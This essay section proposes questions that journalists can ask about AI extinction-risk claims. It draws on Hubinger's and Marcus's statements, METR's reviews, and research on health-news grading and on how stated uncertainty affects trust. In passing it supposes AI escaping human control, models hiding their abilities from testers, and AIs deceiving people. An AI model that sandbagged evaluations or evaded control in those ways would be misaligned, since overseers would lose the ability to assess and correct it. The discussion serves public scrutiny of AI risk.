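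Anthropic's reason may well be genuine, since publishing a method for faster AI research could speed up what people fear. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, as they once had to trust Hubinger's. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about METR's work as "we" but speaks for herself, argues against relying on such trust. She says that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators are any good. She admits that METR fell short of this in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where it described its methods but didn't share its prompts or code.

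None of METR's reviews tests an extinction claim, because they cover models that existed in 2026 and Hubinger's estimate concerns superintelligence. METR's findings are compatible with his number and with a much smaller one, so a reporter who cites them as proof that the warnings are overblown or justified has misread them. However, the November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so a journalist can ask Anthropic about each item that METR couldn't.

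## What would good scrutiny ask?

Medical reporters already have a list of questions for the claims they cover. Between 2005 and 2018, the American website HealthNewsReview.org used ten of them to grade news stories about drugs, tests, operations and diets. Its results give some idea of how useful a similar list could be to reporters covering extinction claims.

### Ten questions for medical stories

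Two or three trained reviewers read each story and marked it satisfactory or unsatisfactory on each question, unless the question didn't apply. Schwitzer (2013), in *Addressing tensions when popular media and evidence-based care collide*, gives the results for 1,854 stories by leading American news organisations:

| Does the story... | Satisfactory |
|---|---|
| discuss the costs? | 30% |
| quantify the benefits? | 34% |
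| explain and quantify the harms? | 35% |
| grasp the quality of the evidence? | 39% |
| compare the treatment with the alternatives? | 43% |
| use independent sources and identify conflicts of interest? | 55% |
| make clear whether people can get the treatment? | 76% |
| avoid making a condition sound worse or more common than it is? | 78% |
| establish what is really new? | 78% |
| go beyond a news release? | 92% |

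The stories did well on information that press offices readily volunteer, such as what is new about a treatment and where to get it. They did badly on costs, harms and evidence, which reporters usually have to ask about. Schwitzer (2024), who founded the site, advises people who hear only about a treatment's benefits to "run for the hills". Coverage of Evan Hubinger's estimate had a similar gap. Many outlets quoted the figure, but none of the fifteen articles examined earlier explained how he had reached it.

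One grading rule applies almost unchanged to extinction claims. A story was likely to fail on benefits if it gave only the relative change in a risk. A drug that "halves the risk" may cut it from 2 in 10 to 1 in 10, or from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A p(doom) stated without an outcome or time period has the same defect, because it sounds exact but readers can't tell what it means.

It is less clear that the grades improved journalists' work. *Health Journalism Exhibits Both Improvement and Decline in Quality*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, summarises a study of nearly 2,000 of the site's reviews. The average story met less than half the criteria in 2005–2010 and almost 70% in 2010–2013.

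However, the site stopped routinely grading television in 2009, which would have raised the average even if no reporter had changed anything. According to iMediaEthics' *On The Media Talks to HealthNewsReview*, ABC, CBS and NBC accounted for 27% of the first 855 reviews and 68% of the stories that earned no stars, but only two of the 108 that earned five. By these figures, about 17% of the other outlets' stories earned five stars, compared with less than 1% of the networks'. When the researchers left out television stories, the only improvement that remained statistically significant was that fewer stories exaggerated a condition. The reporting of how often harms occur did not improve, with or without television.

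An Australian site, Media Doctor, used the same ten criteria. *Media Reporting of Health Interventions* (Wilson, Bonevski and colleagues, 2009) compared the earlier and later halves of the site's 1,230 reviews. The share of stories that described harms properly rose from 13% to 18%, and the share that quantified benefits rose from 29% to 36%. The share that dealt properly with the evidence went from 38% to 37%. The gains are small, and other changes in journalism could explain them, because neither study tracked a comparison group of ungraded outlets.

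Reviewers also disagreed about what counts as satisfactory. *Automatic Identification of Information Quality Metrics in Health News Stories* reports that two HealthNewsReview reviewers gave the same rating 74% of the time in a trial with 30 stories. The site closed in December 2018. Nieman Lab reports that it had lost funding and reached an impasse over how to criticise news outlets constructively.

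A checklist is good at revealing what stories leave out, but there is only weak evidence that publishing the grades leads reporters to include it. Timing may be part of the reason, because Media Doctor's reviews appeared about two weeks after it found a story, when most of the audience had moved on. A reporter who asks the checklist's questions in an interview can still put the answers in the story.

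### Eight questions for an extinction claim

The answers in this table are invented, apart from the general type:

| Question | A strong answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What outcome do you mean, and by when? | "Everyone dead by the end of 2036." | "It could be catastrophic." |
| 2. On what conditions? | "If companies keep up their present pace and no treaty stops them." | "On our current path." |
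| 3. What are the steps, and which is the weakest? | Four or five steps, with the least certain one named | "It would be much smarter than us." |
| 4. What evidence bears on that step today? | A test or incident that concerns the weakest step, and what it leaves open | A list of impressive things AI can do |
| 5. How did you reach the number, and what range would you accept? | "I multiplied three guesses. Anything from 3% to 30% seems reasonable to me." | "Lots of experts say something similar." |
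| 6. What would you expect to see if you were wrong? | A particular sign, with a date | "By the time we know, it will be too late." |
| 7. Who competent disagrees with you, and at which step? | A named critic and the step that the critic rejects | "People who haven't looked into it." |
| 8. What do you know first-hand? | What the speaker saw, what they heard and what they inferred | "If you had seen what I've seen..." |

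Good scrutiny should first ask what outcome is being predicted and by when, because the other answers depend on this. An explanation of how AI could take power doesn't explain how everyone would die, and nobody can assess a probability without knowing which outcome it refers to. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 1–10%. This is a good short answer because it gives an outcome, a deadline and a range.

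When a forecast includes conditions, listeners can learn what might prevent the disaster. In September 2026 Paul Christiano wrote, in a post quoted by Axios, that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could die" if that happens. A listener can see that better alignment is supposed to help. The change from "expect" to "could" also suggests that Christiano is surer about the loss of control than about the deaths. The phrase "on our current path" sounds like a condition, but listeners can't learn from it what would have to change.

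When an interviewer asks a guest for the steps that would lead to extinction, the guest only needs to explain how each step could happen, not predict dates or name culprits. The interviewer should then ask which step is least certain and what evidence there is for it. Otherwise the conversation can settle on the step with the strongest support. AI has made enormous progress in mathematics and programming, and a guest could talk about that truthfully for an hour without showing whether an AI that had escaped human control would kill everyone.

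Good scrutiny would also ask how the speaker reached the number. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, discusses Hubinger's estimate in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argues that most people without technical training, including journalists, assume that "10%" from someone in Hubinger's job is an expert estimate, but no established field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Gold would like people to stop giving such numbers. Asking about them seems better, because even a gut feeling tells listeners how worried the speaker is, provided they know it is a gut feeling.

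Although a probability already expresses uncertainty, a speaker can put a range around it to show how far they could imagine moving after another week of thought or a long argument with a well-informed critic. The top of Hilton's range is ten times the bottom, so listeners have little reason to make much of the difference between 4% and 6%.

"By the time we know, it will be too late" may well be true of the last step, but the earlier steps should leave traces. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain account of AI is right. If it is right, there is an 80% chance that models will start hiding their abilities from testers within a year. If it is wrong, the chance is 40%. If a year of careful testing then finds nothing of the kind, the odds change by this factor:

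P(no sign if right) / P(no sign if wrong) = 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3

The odds fall from 1:9 to 1:27, and the probability from 10% to about 3.6%. Such a test is far more informative than another year without an AI takeover.

A guest who can name a competent critic and the step in the argument where they disagree has probably understood the objection. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports on security experts who think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. They disagree with Jacob Coxon mainly about what follows from those incidents. An interviewer could ask Coxon what the experts have missed, and ask the experts which further incident would worry them more.

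The last question is which of the guest's claims are established facts and which are interpretation. For example, Coxon had said that many people at OpenAI haven't fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic have but feel locked in a race. Open Magazine told its readers that this was his interpretation of the companies' motives, not an established fact. If a guest is on the programme mainly because of where they used to work, it makes sense to ask this question first.

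### Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade"

The table compares the eight questions with the posts that news outlets quoted in September 2026, as given most fully by Fox Business:

| Question | What Hubinger's posts answer | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | AI kills all humans, within the next decade | nothing important |
| Conditions | the danger comes from superintelligence, not present models | whether the estimate allows for treaties, pauses or better safeguards |
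| Steps | AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent and isn't aligned | how everyone would then die, and which step is weakest |
| Evidence | self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic had thought; there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | evidence about the later steps |
| Number and range | a personal estimate with a lower limit of 10% | the method and the upper limit |
| Signs of being wrong | none | everything |
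| Competent critics | none | everything |
| First-hand knowledge | what colleagues believe, and the state of Anthropic's alignment work | how much of the estimate rests on this |

Hubinger did better than a reader of the headlines might think. He gave an outcome and a date, said where the danger would come from, and admitted something awkward about his own employer. He was replying to a former colleague on social media, where nobody had asked him for a full explanation, and his research papers may fill some of the gaps. So the details he left out are worth asking him about, but they aren't evidence that he is wrong.

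At least one outlet, the Bahraini news site GDN Online, pointed out the most important omission, noting that Hubinger "did not spell out" how he thought AI could wipe out humans. Any reporter could have reported this from the posts alone.

A reporter who reached him could fill several blanks at once by asking for the probability of each step. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that he put the chance of superintelligence within the decade at 60%, the chance that people then lose control of it at 50%, and the chance that everyone dies as a result at 40%:

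0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 12%

A critic might accept the first two figures but put the third at 5%, arguing that some people would survive almost anything, which would bring the total to 1.5%. The two would still agree on a 30% chance of losing control of a superintelligence within ten years, and would probably want many of the same precautions, although their extinction estimates differ by a factor of eight. Readers who saw only "12%" and "1.5%" would not know how much the two agreed.

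### Marcus's "not by 2030"

Journalists should ask the same questions about confident denials. Two days after Hubinger's post, for example, Gary Marcus told readers that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030.

Its outcome and date are clear but narrow. Less than a month later, Marcus warned that AI will kill people and that letting companies police themselves isn't enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He rejects the extinction claim but still considers AI dangerous, so a reporter who books him as the guest who thinks AI is safe has misunderstood his position.

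The date also makes his denial easier to reconcile with Hubinger's estimate than the headlines suggest. If someone puts the risk at exactly 10% over the decade and expects it to stay the same from year to year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is only about 4.4%. That person would consider Marcus's headline more than 95% likely to come true. If humanity survives to 2031, that will be very weak evidence that Marcus reasoned better than Hubinger. An interviewer could find out how much the two disagree by asking Marcus about 2036.

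Marcus says more than Hubinger does about conditions and steps. He complains that nobody has properly explained how everyone would die, doubts that machines will try to take over anytime soon, and says that they aren't superintelligent yet. A believer therefore knows which steps to argue about. But part of the denial depends on timing. Talking Points Memo quoted Marcus's comment on Coxon's warning, in which he wrote that he disagreed with Coxon "around timing" and that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. The denial's weakest step may therefore be a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and the question about evidence should focus on that forecast.

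The words "is not going to" in Marcus's headline imply a probability without stating it. People use those words for chances as different as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million. Multiplied by the more than 8 billion people alive, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction comes to more than 8 million expected deaths. An interviewer could ask Marcus what probability he has in mind and how he arrived at it.

He could also explain what has changed since 2023, when he was less certain. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he imagined people using AI to manipulate the markets, America mistakenly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know", he said. He may have seen new evidence since then, or he may only be denying that extinction will happen by a certain date. He may also be denying only scenarios in which machines set out to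 kill people, since nobody in his 2023 story intends extinction.

The question about first-hand knowledge also applies to Marcus, who says that people who predict doom know nothing about how war works. He is a cognitive scientist, so a reporter can ask what he relies on to judge how a war between people and machines would go. He might cite military historians, whom the reporter could then interview.

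### Which questions fit the time available?

Nobody can ask all eight questions in five minutes, but three leave about 100 seconds each for the question and its answer. The presenter can state the outcome and date in the introduction, after checking them with the guest beforehand, and then ask:

- How do we get from an AI that people can't control to everyone being dead?
- How did you arrive at your number?
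- What should we expect to see in the next year if you're wrong?

The first question is about the step that guests most often skip. The other two take seconds to ask, and a guest without an answer can quickly say so. If the guest hasn't given a number, the presenter can ask how sure they are.

Television has a poor record with this kind of detail. In Wilson and colleagues' sample, stories from commercial current-affairs programmes met 33% of the criteria on average, compared with 58% for broadsheet newspapers. But one such programme's story on corrective contact lenses fell short on only one of the ten criteria, so good answers are possible in this format.

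A reporter with only hours to write a story needs a different set of questions, because the speaker may not be reachable in time. The reporter can usually find the outcome, the date and the conditions in the original post, and should copy them exactly. The reporter can also separate what the speaker witnessed from what the speaker predicts. If there is time for one call, the reporter should call a competent person who disagrees and ask which step in the argument they reject. The reporter can then add a sentence on what the speaker hasn't explained.

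A long interview has time for many questions, but the interviewer can still spend too much of it on the wrong ones. Many of Ross Douthat's objections to Daniel Kokotajlo were about speed, although Kokotajlo's argument depended much more on whether AIs could deceive people. An interviewer who asks in the first ten minutes for the weakest step in the guest's argument can spend most of the next hour on that step, the evidence for it, and what would count against it.

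### Is it unreasonable to ask for more?

Some people inside AI companies can't answer fully. They may have signed confidentiality agreements, and some evidence is dangerous to share, since proof that a model can design a pathogen might help someone make one. But most of the eight questions can be answered without secret information. Hubinger could explain what he multiplied, or say which critic he takes most seriously, without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

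When the evidence really is secret, a reporter can still ask what kind it is, which step of the argument it supports, and whether anyone outside the company has examined it. A company could answer that it ran an internal test of whether models hide their abilities, and that an outside evaluator has seen the results. That would inform readers while revealing very little. No company has observed a superintelligence killing people, so confidential evidence can support only the earlier steps.

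Forlini wants more specifics from insiders but also sees a possible benefit in Coxon's lack of detail. Other researchers may find it easier to speak up if they don't feel that they have to prove everything first. This is a good reason to publish an incomplete warning, but a reporter can do that and still tell readers what is missing.

People can agree on a precaution without agreeing on the exact risk. As Axios points out, almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and for extinction a much smaller chance would be bad enough. But to choose between precautions, people need to know how much each danger adds to the risk. Suppose the total risk is 5%, of which 4 percentage points come from AI that escapes control and 1 from people who use AI to make a pathogen. Halving the danger from escaped AI lowers the total to 3%, while halving the danger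 from pathogens lowers it only to 4.5%. If the shares were reversed, halving the danger from pathogens would be the better choice, although the total would still be 5%.

A more serious worry is that questions become a way to delay action. Proof that AI can kill everyone would come too late to be useful, and an industry that wants to avoid regulation can always ask for one more study. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, note that during the Covid-19 pandemic governments had to make important decisions every day and often couldn't wait for better figures, or would have caused considerable harm by waiting. They also mention the concern that sceptics and political opponents may exploit admissions of uncertainty.

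None of the eight questions requires proof, however. "I can't tell you how the last step would happen, and here is why it worries me anyway" is a good answer. A reporter can accurately write that Hubinger hasn't explained how he reached his figure, but one who writes that there is no evidence for it is claiming to know more than the posts show. An unexplained 10% gives readers little reason to raise their own estimate and no reason to lower it to zero. Someone who says "I'll worry when you prove it" is starting from a probability close to zero and should justify that starting point.

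### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers may also fear that admitting a number is a guess will make people stop listening. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested a similar concern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, running four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text that gave a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, in this case from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The participants then rated how far they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report, with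 these average scores:

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the vague warning clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers. In a second experiment, on unemployment alone, the range again did not significantly reduce trust. The vague warning again lowered trust in the number, but this time not in the writers. Halving or doubling the range's width made little difference. Readers apparently minded being told that a figure was uncertain without being told how uncertain.

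These figures described the present or the past, but an extinction claim is about the future. Kerr and colleagues also tested forecasts. They first showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for Covid-19. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either current or predicted numbers of Covid-19 deaths. Including a range had at most a small effect on how trustworthy people found the number, whether it was current or predicted. In the 12-country survey, it had no effect on how trustworthy they found the source. Vague statements could lower trust in both the number and the source.

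Results differ between studies. In another study, cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. All of these figures were also based on data. A range around a personal judgement about extinction has much less data behind it and could make a guess look more scientific than it is, so a speaker who gives one should also explain that it is a judgement. Some listeners may then trust the number less, which would be reasonable.

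Still, the experiments suggest that a speaker would lose less trust by saying "somewhere between 3% and 30%, and that's a judgement" than by saying "nobody really knows". Hubinger's "more than 10%" gives only the lower end of a range, so a reporter could ask him for the upper end.
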